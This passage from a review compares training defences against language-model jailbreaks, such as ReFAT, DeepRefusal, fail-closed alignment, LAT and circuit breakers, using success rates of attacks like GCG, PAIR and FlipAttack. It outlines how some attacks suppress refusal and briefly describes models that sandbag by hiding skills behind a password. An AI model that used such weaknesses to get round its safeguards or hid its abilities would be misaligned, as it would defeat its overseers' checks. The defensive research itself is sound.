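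To justify the shortcut, Yu and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction comes close to the most damaging alteration. They compared it with 99 random directions of the same length, and ranked all 100 by how far each pushed the model from refusing towards answering. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. This gives the shortcut only limited support, because activations in these models have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction among so many rarely has much effect on any particular behaviour. A deliberate search like LAT's might find a considerably more damaging alteration than any of the 100.

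DeepRefusal, the method proposed in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, fixes one refusal direction before training and removes it at random places. For the activation *h* of a given token at a given layer, the rule is

*h*′ = *h* − *QM*(*u* · *h*)*u*

where *u* is the scaled refusal direction, as before. *Q* is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, drawn once for each layer. *M* is a similar draw for each token at that layer. With *p* at 0.5, the removal affects half the layers and half the tokens in each of them, or about a quarter of all activations. Because the gaps keep moving, the model can't rely on one fixed place to recover its refusal.

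DeepRefusal has a second component that does not use the refusal direction. In some training examples, the reply already begins with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model must break off and refuse, which teaches it to stop even after it has started to comply.

Coalson and Hong object that both methods protect refusal against the loss of one direction, which leaves the model free to depend on some other single direction. Their alternative, fail-closed alignment, repeats the repair:

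1. Use optimisation to find a direction that currently controls refusal, with the method Wollschläger and colleagues developed.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far, and remove everything on the list from the activations.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests in that state, and to keep answering harmless requests as it did originally, with nothing removed.
4. Start again with the retrained model. The main experiments allow ten rounds.

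The directions on the list may overlap, so subtracting them one by one could remove the same part of an activation twice. The method therefore builds a matrix *Q*ₖ whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together cover the same space as the first *k* directions. The removal is then

*h*′ = *h* − *Q*ₖ*Q*ₖᵀ*h*

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (3, 4, 5), and the two directions found so far are (1, 0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0). Together, these directions span all combinations of the first two numbers, so the formula sets both numbers to zero and leaves (0, 0, 5). Calculating each direction's share separately and subtracting both would give about (−3.5, 0.5, 5), which still has a large component along the first direction.

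The training loss has a part for harmful requests and a part for harmless ones:

*L*_safe = −Σₜ log *f*′(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

*L*_util = Σₜ KL( *f*₀(· | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) ‖ *f*(· | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) )

*L* = E[*L*_safe] + *λ*E[*L*_util]

In the first line, *f*′ is the model with the listed directions removed, and *y*ₜ is the next token of a refusal, so the loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The second line compares the probabilities that the original model, *f*₀, and the model in training, *f*, give to the next token of a helpful answer, and is zero when they match. The weight *λ* sets how much this comparison counts.

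The choice of *λ* greatly affects how often the model complies with harmless requests. On Gemma-2-2B, setting *λ* to zero brought the attack success rate (ASR) down to 0.1%, but the model complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests. With *λ* at 2, compliance rose to 94.5% and the ASR to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong set *λ* to 1.

### ReFAT against R2D2, CAT and LAT

In the first comparison, from 2024, Yu and colleagues tested each version of a model on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges. The table shows their results averaged over the four text attacks from their causal study: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (the genetic algorithm) and the human-written templates.

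| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.6% | 70.9% | 34.8% |
| Refusal training | 16.5% | 41.6% | 26.5% |
| R2D2 | 12.4% | 27.2% | not tested |
| CAT | 9.2% | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| LAT | 9.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ReFAT | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.2% |

The cleanest comparison is between ReFAT and refusal training, which use the same data and differ only in whether the refusal direction is removed during training. Removing it cut the ASR by more than half on all three models, which is good evidence that training this way helps. The result doesn't show that the diagnosis was needed, because the table has no run that removed a different direction, such as a random one.

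ReFAT's lead over LAT is much less secure. It is 1.2 percentage points on one model, Llama-3-8B, and Yu and colleagues used the LAT developers' own model instead of training one on their own data. ReFAT had the lower ASR under PAIR (11.5% versus 20.7%), but LAT had the lower ASR under GCG (9.1% versus 13.3%). Without PAIR, LAT would have the lower average ASR, at 5.1% versus 6.6%. ReFAT's lead over CAT on Mistral-7B is better supported, because ReFAT had the lower ASR under all four attacks. The largest gap was again under PAIR, at 21.8% versus 45.7%.

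Some of these attacks were also too weak on Llama-3-8B to tell the defences apart. With no attack, the ReFAT version gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests and the LAT version to 3.3%. Against the ReFAT version, AutoDAN succeeded on only 0.9% of requests and the templates on 5.5%, both lower than the rate with no attack.

ReFAT also benefited from some tuning. Its developers tried four removal probabilities and four sets of layers on a small sample of requests. They ran R2D2 and CAT with default settings after finding that small changes often made both much worse. They acknowledge that a more careful search might improve the results.

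In several of the attacks that still worked on ReFAT, GCG had pushed the Llama model into answering in slang or in a language other than English. The diagnosis may have missed these cases because Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions. They suggest using a more varied set. Any developer who diagnoses refusal in one kind of text and deploys the model to people who write in many others would face the same problem.

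### What the two halves of DeepRefusal contribute

DeepRefusal combines training on a diagnosed weakness with an ordinary kind of training example. Its developers tested each component alone on Llama-3-8B against two attacks, GCG and CodeAttack. CodeAttack presents a harmful request as a programming task.

| Training on Llama-3-8B | ASR under GCG | ASR under CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 62.0% | 58.8% |
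| With harmful openings | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| With random removal of the direction | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Removing the refusal direction accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful CodeAttack attacks. Against GCG, neither ingredient helped much alone, but the two together almost eliminated the attack. The GCG figures come from only 100 requests, but the gap between 50% and 2% is far too large to be explained by the small sample. GCG succeeded more often after plain refusal training than before any extra training, when it had succeeded on only 24% of requests.

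Training on a diagnosed weakness produced its most striking result against CodeAttack, which comes close to testing an unseen attack family. CodeAttack succeeded in 49.2% of attempts against Llama-3-8B trained with LAT, compared with 0.2% against the same model trained with DeepRefusal. GCG succeeded in 2.0% of attempts against both versions. DeepRefusal also stopped every CodeAttack attempt on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

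On Mistral-7B, DeepRefusal did little to stop CodeAttack, which succeeded on 73.5% of requests, compared with 77.5% after refusal training and 86.5% with no extra training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* notes only in general terms that a model's size, architecture and training data can affect the defence. One possible reason for the weak result is that Mistral-7B had little refusal behaviour to diagnose. It answered 36.7% of plain harmful requests, while Llama-3-8B answered 2.4%. A developer using another model would need to repeat the test on it before relying on the Llama result.

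The researchers also tried recomputing the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, but found the recomputed direction unstable. The ASR rose to 14.0% under GCG and 7.5% under CodeAttack, so they kept the direction fixed. Yu and colleagues did not have this problem, and nobody has explained the difference.

Removing more protects the model better but also increases over-refusal, which the researchers measured on 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. With *p* at 0.1, the model refused 22.0% of these prompts and GCG succeeded 34% of the time. At 0.5, the setting the researchers chose, the model refused 28.5% and GCG succeeded 2% of the time. At 1, the model refused almost half and GCG never succeeded.

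### The five-model comparison of 2026

In 2026, Coalson and Hong ran a broader test on five models with six attacks: the four from the ReFAT study, a method that rewrites requests as persuasive arguments, and FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reordering its text. They compared fail-closed alignment with DeepRefusal, LAT, CAT and augmented refusal training, which uses harmful openings much as DeepRefusal does but removes no direction. Each model's ASR is averaged over the six attacks. Compliance is the share of harmless requests answered, averaged over XSTest's risky-looking prompts and a set of ordinary instructions.

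| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mean ASR | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.2% | 10.9% | 40.9% | 47.5% | 28.5% | 28.4% | 95.4% |
| Augmented refusal training | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 39.6% | 9.0% | 11.11% | 77.8% |
| CAT | 8.8% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 6.6% | 1.0% | 4.53% | 70.5% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 2.7% | 3.25% | 76.9% |
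| LAT | 1.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 2.08% | 77.6% |
| Fail-closed | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 1.64% | 88.5% |

Fail-closed alignment has the lowest average, followed by LAT and then DeepRefusal. LAT beats fail-closed alignment on the two largest models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. LAT's search does not use the refusal direction, yet it did better than training on that direction alone, as DeepRefusal does, and nearly as well as training on a series of such directions, as fail-closed alignment does. If diagnosis were decisive, DeepRefusal should have beaten LAT comfortably.

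The gap between fail-closed alignment and LAT is 0.44 percentage points. To see whether it could be chance, Coalson and Hong resampled their prompts 10,000 times and recalculated the averages. The 95% interval ran from 0.89 points in favour of their method to almost zero. Adjusted for the four comparisons they made, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The leads over the other three methods were clearly significant.

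This test accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. It treats the attacks as fixed, although the choice of attacks matters more. Fail-closed alignment did much better against PAIR, with an average ASR of 2.3% against 9.3% for LAT. On the other five attacks LAT did better, averaging 0.6% against 1.5%. That advantage comes almost entirely from FlipAttack, which succeeded on 21.5% of requests to the fail-closed version of Gemma-2-9B and on none to the LAT version. Without PAIR and FlipAttack, both methods average between 0.6% and 0.8%. A different choice of attacks could have reversed the order, and the six did not include CodeAttack, on which DeepRefusal and LAT had differed sharply in 2025.

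ReFAT's biggest advantages over CAT and LAT were also under PAIR, so training without refusal directions may help particularly against requests that another model keeps rewording. But DeepRefusal doesn't fit this pattern, since its average under PAIR was 10.9%, slightly worse than LAT's.

Fail-closed alignment also had an advantage in how its developers chose the final model. Each training run produces ten versions, one per round, and they kept the one with the lowest ASR on 50 separate prompts, using five of the six attacks from the main test. They generated these attacks against the original model, which limits the overlap, but the choice still favours versions that resist those kinds of attack. For the other methods, they used released models where available and the recommended settings otherwise.

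The poor average for augmented refusal training comes mostly from Gemma-2-9B. On the other four models, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged about 4%. On Gemma-2-9B, FlipAttack succeeded on 82% of requests both before and after the training. Coalson and Hong found that FlipAttack cut this model's activation along its refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored that activation, the ASR fell to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. This is a restoration test like the one by Yu and colleagues, and the random control makes it unusually convincing. It covers only one attack on one model, but in that case ordinary retraining had left the diagnosed weakness in place, and the attack depended on it.

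Coalson and Hong also tested an attack that keeps trying random variations of the same request. With up to 7,200 tries per request, it succeeded on 98% of requests to the original Llama-2-7B. The success rate was 14% after fail-closed alignment, 20% after LAT and 24% after DeepRefusal. The order reversed on Gemma-2-2B, where the rate was 8% after DeepRefusal, 10% after LAT and 12% after fail-closed alignment.

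### Harmless requests

The clearest advantage of fail-closed alignment over LAT is that its models refuse fewer harmless requests. They answered 88.5% of them, compared with 77.6% for LAT. Most of the gap comes from XSTest, where the averages were 79.6% and 61.2%, while on ordinary instructions they were 97.5% and 94.0%. The difference would therefore matter most to someone with a legitimate question on a sensitive subject, such as a nurse asking about overdoses.

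Coalson and Hong included 200 XSTest prompts in the training data for fail-closed alignment. These were separate from the 50 test prompts, but prompts from one benchmark resemble each other, so training on them probably raised the score. That can't fully explain the result, because DeepRefusal's training data also included XSTest prompts and its models answered only 59.6%.

They later repeated the comparison with DeepRefusal on Granite-4.1-8B, a 2026 model. DeepRefusal stopped slightly more attacks, with an ASR of 0.7% against 1.9%. But it lowered XSTest compliance from 94% to 38%, while the fail-closed version answered every prompt. Most developers would presumably accept the extra 1.2 points of ASR to avoid refusing more than half of these prompts.

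Over-refusal figures vary so much between studies that comparing them is risky. Yu and colleagues reported that LAT's version of Llama-3-8B complied with 98.0% of XSTest prompts, but Coalson and Hong measured 60.0% for LAT on the same base model. The first study used 100 prompts and scored the responses with the same judges it used to detect harmful answers, while the second used 50 prompts and looked for typical refusal phrases. Chen and colleagues, using a different benchmark of borderline questions, found that the LAT version refused 38.4%, which is closer to the second result. If the judges in the first study missed many refusals, its 97.6% compliance figure for ReFAT may also be too high.

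In the ReFAT study, Yu and colleagues also counted refusals on 5,700 general-knowledge questions that a model should answer. ReFAT's three models refused 0, 2 and 6 questions, while R2D2 and CAT refused up to 15. These defences thus seem to cause unnecessary refusals mostly on borderline requests and very rarely on plain ones.

Protecting a model can also reduce its general ability. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 75.4 to 72.4 after DeepRefusal and to 60.4 after LAT. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of 10, DeepRefusal caused the larger drop, from 6.9 to 5.9, while LAT lowered the score to 6.5. In the five-model comparison, fail-closed alignment averaged 6.3 on MT-Bench and LAT averaged 5.9.

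### Computing time

The clearest advantage of the diagnosis-guided methods is that they need less computation. The table gives the number of forward and backward passes for each update of the weights. Backward passes calculate how to change the weights or the input. The counts for ReFAT, R2D2, CAT and LAT come from Yu and colleagues, and the other two come from Coalson and Hong.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
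|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 |
| CAT and LAT | 11 | 11 |
| Fail-closed | about 2 | about 2 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 |
| DeepRefusal | 1 | 1 |

CAT and LAT run several rounds of search before each update. ReFAT needs only an occasional extra forward pass to recompute its direction, and DeepRefusal computes the direction once, before training.

Yu and colleagues report that R2D2 needs 1,700 times as many total forward and backward passes as ReFAT. That figure matches the ratio for forward passes alone (2,566 ÷ 1.5). Counting both kinds gives 2,572 passes for R2D2 and 2.5 for ReFAT, a ratio of about 1,000. By the same calculation, CAT and LAT each need about 9 times as many passes as ReFAT, close to the tenfold difference they report.

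Total computation also depends on the number of updates, which varies between methods. ReFAT goes through its training data once. Fail-closed alignment goes through roughly 10,000 examples in each of ten rounds and searches for a new direction each time, so its advantage over LAT in total computation may be smaller than the table indicates. However, it still works with fewer rounds or less data. On Gemma-2-2B, most of the benefit came by the sixth or seventh round, and with a quarter of the data the average ASR was 2.2% instead of 1.1%.

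Except for R2D2, these defences take little computing time to train on models of this size. DeepRefusal took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Coalson and Hong estimate that their whole project used 5,200 processor-hours, of which about 6% went on training models and 80% on generating attacks to test them. A developer who wants to know whether a defence works may therefore save little computing time by choosing the one that trains fastest. R2D2's search is slow enough to be an obstacle, and Yu and colleagues gave up on applying it to Gemma-7B because of memory problems and instability.

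These methods also avoid much of the delay that diagnosis would cause during an incident. Researchers have already worked out the role of the refusal direction, and a developer can reuse that finding for any model in which the direction controls refusal. Finding the direction in a new model takes a few hundred example requests. The developer doesn't have to trace each new jailbreak if it works through a direction that the training covered.

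### Tests by other research groups

All the main results above come from researchers testing their own method against someone else's, and few outsiders have checked them. Coalson and Hong provide some confirmation for DeepRefusal, with figures that largely agree with the original ones. Under GCG, they measured an ASR of 2.5% on Llama-3-8B and 5.5% on Llama-2-7B, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports 2.0% and 6.0%.

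ReFAT has fared worse. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its reported results. They used DeepRefusal instead to represent methods that remove a single direction. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with ReFAT, running the training three times on each. They scored each defence on a combination of safety, answer quality, over-refusal and general knowledge. ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of the eight, and LAT on two. However, their attackers could edit the model's weights or write the beginning of its reply, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary text jailbreaks. There still seems to be no independent replication of ReFAT against text attacks, so its 2024 figures deserve less weight.

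Chen and colleagues, who had developed neither method, compared LAT with ROSI, which edits a model's weights with a single vector to strengthen safety. Averaged over six text attacks, LAT had the lower harmfulness score on all three models: 5.1% versus 6.0% on Llama-3-8B, 6.7% versus 8.5% on Mistral-7B, and 5.8% versus 7.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. Both methods greatly increased over-refusal. The LAT models refused 28% to 38% of borderline harmless questions and the ROSI models 31% to 36%, compared with 2% to 7% for the original models. As in the 2026 comparison, LAT did better than a defence built on one direction.

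One explanation is that covering many targets matters more than picking the right one. Chen and colleagues tested this while developing a defence that trains a steering program on simulated jailbreaks in activation space. In one version, the simulation always pushed the model to start its answer with a fixed, agreeable phrase. In the other, it searched, without jailbreak examples, for many directions that each changed the model's behaviour. The second version produced activations that overlapped more with those of all six real attack families, and the finished defence let fewer attacks through. They describe the overlap as a proxy, not causal proof.

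Coalson and Hong found something similar with a method based on diagnosis. On Gemma-2-2B, removing every direction found so far gave an ASR about five times lower than removing only the newest one, with similar compliance and general ability. Their method seems to work well largely because it covers many possible failures, as LAT's search also does. If so, diagnosis is mainly a more efficient way to choose which failures to cover.

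All the text-attack comparisons used models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and none included a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Coalson and Hong warn that their method may not carry over directly to such models, whose refusal may work differently. In the small reasoning model that Yang and colleagues studied, for example, an attack could also work through the reasoning text, and training against changes to the activations may not protect against this.

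## Representation rerouting against adversarial training

The methods compared so far all somehow make a model fail, then train it to refuse anyway. In 2024, Zou and colleagues proposed training without attacks. Their method, circuit breakers, trains on harmful answers regardless of the prompts that might have produced them. They presented it as a way out of the cycle in which developers patch one attack after another. That claim no longer holds, because later attackers got past circuit breakers, but researchers have built many defences on the same idea.

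### How rerouting works

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They removed any examples that closely resembled those in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless prompts from XSTest. For Llama-3-8B, which already refuses most harmful requests, the retain set also contains refusals, so that the training doesn't damage this behaviour.

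Llama-3 posed another problem because a model that is about to refuse a harmful request doesn't have the activations that accompany a harmful answer. Adding examples that contained only the harmful answer, without the request, cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

During training, a program runs the same text through a frozen copy of the original model and through the copy in training. Let *h* be an activation in the original and *h*′ the matching activation in the new copy. The two losses are

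*L*_reroute = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), on harmful text

*L*_retain = ‖*h* − *h*′‖, on text from the retain set

The cosine starts at 1, because the copies are identical, and training lowers it towards 0, where the two activations are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (6, 8) leaves the loss unchanged, because the direction is the same, while (−4, 3) brings the loss to zero. The exact opposite, (−3, −4), also gives a loss of zero, because the loss cannot go below zero, so nothing in the loss pushes the activations past a right angle. The retain loss is the distance between the two activations, which should stay small.

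The total loss at step *t* of *T* is

*L* = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) *L*_reroute + *α*(*t*/2*T*) *L*_retain

where *α* is a constant. At first almost all the weight is on rerouting. Halfway through, the ratio is three to one, and by the last step the two losses count equally. The model thus moves away from harmful states early on, then repairs the damage to everything else.

The whole process took 150 steps and 20 minutes on one A100 processor. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s, according to *MixAT* (2025), which proposes a newer form of adversarial training. That is almost 400 times as much processor time.

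A rerouted model under attack often begins a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text. Rerouting may only block access to the model's ability to produce harmful output, although Zou and colleagues describe it as removing that ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) applied rerouting to test models that hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. Rerouting defeated a technique that otherwise recovered almost all of the hidden skill, but the models still performed nearly as well as before when given the password.

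### Why harmful answers instead of attacks

Countless prompts might get a model to explain identity theft, but the explanations will resemble one another. Zou and colleagues argued that the internal state behind a harmful answer doesn't depend on the attack that produced it. If so, a defence that targets the answers also protects against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Because the model writes an answer one token at a time, the defence has a new chance to interrupt at every token.

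On this argument, a defence has to cover every kind of harm instead of every kind of attack. To test how far protection spreads, the researchers divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong in the category a model was trained on, and in other categories it depended on how similar they were to that one. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, carried over better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less for models based on Mistral-7B than for those based on Llama-3. A developer can probably list harms more completely than attacks, but the defence may still fail on a harm missing from the list.

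The premise is only partly true. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied conversations that approach a harmful request gradually. They gave the Llama-3 circuit breaker model the same harmful answer several times, each time after a different amount of the conversation. As they included more of the conversation, a probe that was 99.9% accurate on single-turn text classed fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The same words can therefore have quite different activations in different contexts. This analysis covers only five conversations, but it fits the finding that 54.2% of automated attacks of this kind succeeded.

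Rerouting gives some protection in long conversations. *D-Judge* (2026) tested the same kind of model against five multi-turn attacks and found an average attack success rate of 17.0%, compared with 45.6% without the defence.

Changing the form of harmful text also weakens the effect of rerouting. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) translated harmful requests and answers into five languages and randomly changed their capitalisation. They measured how far rerouting moved the activations of each variant, relative to the original English version. A ratio of 1 would mean that rerouting affected both equally. The least affected variant of each request averaged 0.63 by straight-line distance and 0.49 by cosine distance.

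### The 2024 comparison with R2D2

Zou and colleagues compared rerouting on Mistral-7B with R2D2, the adversarially trained model that learned to refuse machine-optimised prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in each of their ten tests.

| Test | Original Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
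| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| TAP-T (prompts refined by another model) | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Attacker alters the input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Attacker alters the activations | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% |
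| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did better against GCG, which it had trained on, and against translation attacks. Its lead on translation came mostly from Ukrainian and Thai, while the two defences were about level in Mandarin and Italian. Rerouting did better against every other attack. The last three attacks need more access than an ordinary user has, but rerouting still leads without them. On average, the six text-only attacks succeeded 11.0% of the time against rerouting and 29.4% against R2D2.

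However, the two defences were applied to different fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, with R2D2 starting from Zephyr-7B, so the models may have differed in safety and ability before either defence was added. This also affects their MT-Bench scores for conversation quality, which were 7.53 for rerouting and 6.00 for R2D2. R2D2 probably did some damage of its own, since *MixAT* found that ordinary Zephyr complied with 98.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts and R2D2 with only 33.6%.

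R2D2's results also vary greatly with the requests. PAIR succeeded against it on 59.9% of requests in the 2024 comparison. *MixAT* reports attack success rates of 7.5% on 40 requests from HarmBench and 87.5% on 40 harmful requests from XSTest.

A later test by another group found a smaller gap. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, ran eight attacks on the public versions of both models. The average ASR was 11.7% for rerouting and 23.1% for R2D2. When they retrained the circuit breaker on their own data, its average rose to 19.2%, about four points below R2D2. Training text seems to matter nearly as much as the choice between these two methods.

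### Harmless requests

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 real, non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral, while R2D2 refused 10.6%. Llama-3's general ability barely changed, with its MT-Bench score falling from 8.05 to 8.00. For a service that receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, rerouting Llama-3 would still add 4,000 refusals a day.

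Over-refusal was much higher on harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. Yousefpour and colleagues found that the public Llama-3 circuit breaker complied with only 52.4% of them, compared with 92.0% for the original model. On XSTest it complied as often as the original, probably because its retain set had included XSTest prompts. Their own retrained circuit breaker complied with 89.2% of the jailbreak lookalikes, so better training data can prevent most of this over-refusal. *X-Boundary* (2025), which adds an explicit boundary between harmful and harmless activations, protected Llama-3 from one multi-turn attack as well as circuit breakers did, with an over-refusal rate about 20% lower.

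### A probe trained on the same text

Changing the model may not be necessary. Zou and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the same two sets of text to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network (an MLP), which can learn curved boundaries. Each probe read the activations at every token of the reply and replaced the reply with a refusal if any token looked harmful. They set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many WildChat requests as the rerouted models did.

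| Defence | Mistral-7B: ASR | Mistral-7B: over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: ASR | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| MLP probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

These averages cover five of the ten tests. On Mistral, the MLP probe did slightly better than rerouting against human-written jailbreaks and altered embeddings. It trailed rerouting most on plain requests, where its ASR was 12.5% versus 4.9%. The attackers did not know about the probe, so these results may overstate how well it works. Even so, monitoring the activations throughout the reply, without altering them, achieved most of the reduction in ASR.

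### Successors and matched comparisons

Yousefpour and colleagues designed a successor called RepBend. It pushes harmful activations away by distance instead of angle, and also pulls them towards one another so that the model responds consistently to harmful requests. They trained RepBend, rerouting and several other methods on the same data, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons. One of the other methods, NPO, trains the model to make harmful answers less likely without targeting its activations. The results on Llama-3-8B were as follows.

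| Method | ASR, five attacks without access to the model | ASR, three attacks with access | Compliance with harmless jailbreak lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 1.1% | 26.5% | 43.2% |
| Rerouting | 2.9% | 18.0% | 89.2% |
| RepBend | 3.0% | 3.3% | 89.2% |

Training on output alone stopped more ordinary text attacks than the other methods, but it also made the model refuse more than half of these harmless prompts. Methods that work on activations struck a much better balance between stopping attacks and answering harmless prompts. On these Llama-3 figures, RepBend would have no advantage over rerouting for a hosted model whose users can send only text, although on Mistral it cut the ASR for the same five attacks from 13.9% to 3.5%.

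RepBend may also harm a model's abilities more than its developers found. They reported a small drop in Llama-3's average ability score, from 67.1 to 65.9. Simko and colleagues tested the public model and found that its score on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 49.1, while the circuit breaker model's score did not fall.

Simko and colleagues also showed that the circuit breaker loss is a special case of a more general one. Rerouting moves harmful activations away from their original positions, but nothing in its loss keeps them away from harmless activations or groups them together. Their triplet loss adds both constraints. Under a stronger version of GCG, the ASR on Llama-3 was 13.8% for the public circuit breaker and zero for the triplet model. A version without the two additions performed much like a circuit breaker, which suggests that the gain came from the additions rather than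 the new training data.

They then added adversarial training, using a small network that learns to elicit harmful answers by altering activations. This lowered the ASR of attacks on the embeddings from 12.2% to 4.9%, but the stronger version of GCG succeeded on 3 of the 80 requests instead of none. Training took up to 12 hours on one processor, so the combination loses much of rerouting's speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a similarly modest benefit from combining circuit breakers with latent adversarial training (LAT), which performed about as well overall as circuit breakers alone but tended to resist some attacks on the input better.

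The tests by Simko and colleagues also show why ASRs for circuit breakers need particularly careful interpretation. Under embedding attacks, one judge gave the circuit breaker model an ASR of 90.2% and another gave it 29.3%. The first judge tends to score a response by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense, and a circuit breaker often makes a response that starts out harmful turn into nonsense.

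Adversarial training has improved, and R2D2 no longer represents it well. *MixAT* rewrites harmful requests as persuasive text and then searches for damaging changes to their embeddings. On Zephyr-7B, at least one of the seven attacks tested succeeded on 15.0% of requests, compared with 77.5% for R2D2. Training took about two hours on one newer processor. The evaluation didn't include circuit breakers.

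Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, did include them. They argue that ordinary adversarial training searches thoroughly around each training prompt but uses too few prompts, and that this is why putting a request in the past tense can defeat it. Like rerouting, their method starts from harmful answers. A generator works backwards from each answer to produce many prompts that could plausibly lead to it, and the developer runs continuous adversarial training on those prompts.

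They also prove a bound on what this can miss. Let *M* be the largest possible loss on any prompt and *ε* the average mismatch between generated and real prompts for a given answer. Then

|*R*_real − *R*_generated| ≤ 2*Mε*

where *R* is the average worst-case loss. The guarantee is only as good as the generator, and nobody knows *ε* for real attackers. In tests on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, they report considerably better robustness than earlier methods.

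For newer models, the closest matched evidence comes from *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). Consistency training teaches a model to treat a jailbreak prompt like the plain request inside it, with one version matching activations and another matching outputs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of fixed attack templates on harmful requests not used in training.

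| Model | No added training | Matching activations | Matching output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% |

Matching activations was clearly better on the two Qwen models, but the confidence intervals overlap on the other two. Neither version is rerouting, and both need examples of attacks. Still, the results support the view that training on activations often generalises better than training on output.

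### Does rerouting count as diagnosis?

Representation rerouting isn't a diagnosis-guided defence, because it isn't based on a tested account of what jailbreaks change inside the model. Its developers didn't compare a jailbreak with the plain request, restore a missing component or establish why any attack worked. The method is called "circuit breakers", but they didn't trace a circuit, and they dismissed earlier attempts to find and remove harmful circuits as insufficient.

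The results for different targets also show how little the method relies on a particular mechanism. On Mistral, sending harmful activations towards random directions gave a slightly lower ASR than rerouting them to a right angle to their original direction (6.1% versus 7.0%), but reduced the model's ability somewhat. On Llama-3, random directions gave a higher ASR (9.7% versus 2.5%) but still worked.

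Patch-and-retrain isn't an accurate label for the original method either. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) classes circuit breakers as training against existing attacks, but the 2024 training data consisted of harmful requests and answers, not jailbreak prompts. The label better fits some successors, such as the method of Simko and colleagues, who trained on a collection that includes many jailbreak prompts. Rerouting is best described as training the model's activations on harmful output, so its successes show the value of working inside the model but are not evidence that tracing the cause of a jailbreak helps.

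Two defences from 2026 come closer to tracing the mechanism. *AnchorRep* (2026) uses the refusal direction as its target, which Zou and colleagues had left for future work. On Llama-3-8B, the direction hardly changed when the researchers recomputed it with different random samples, so it is at least a stable target.

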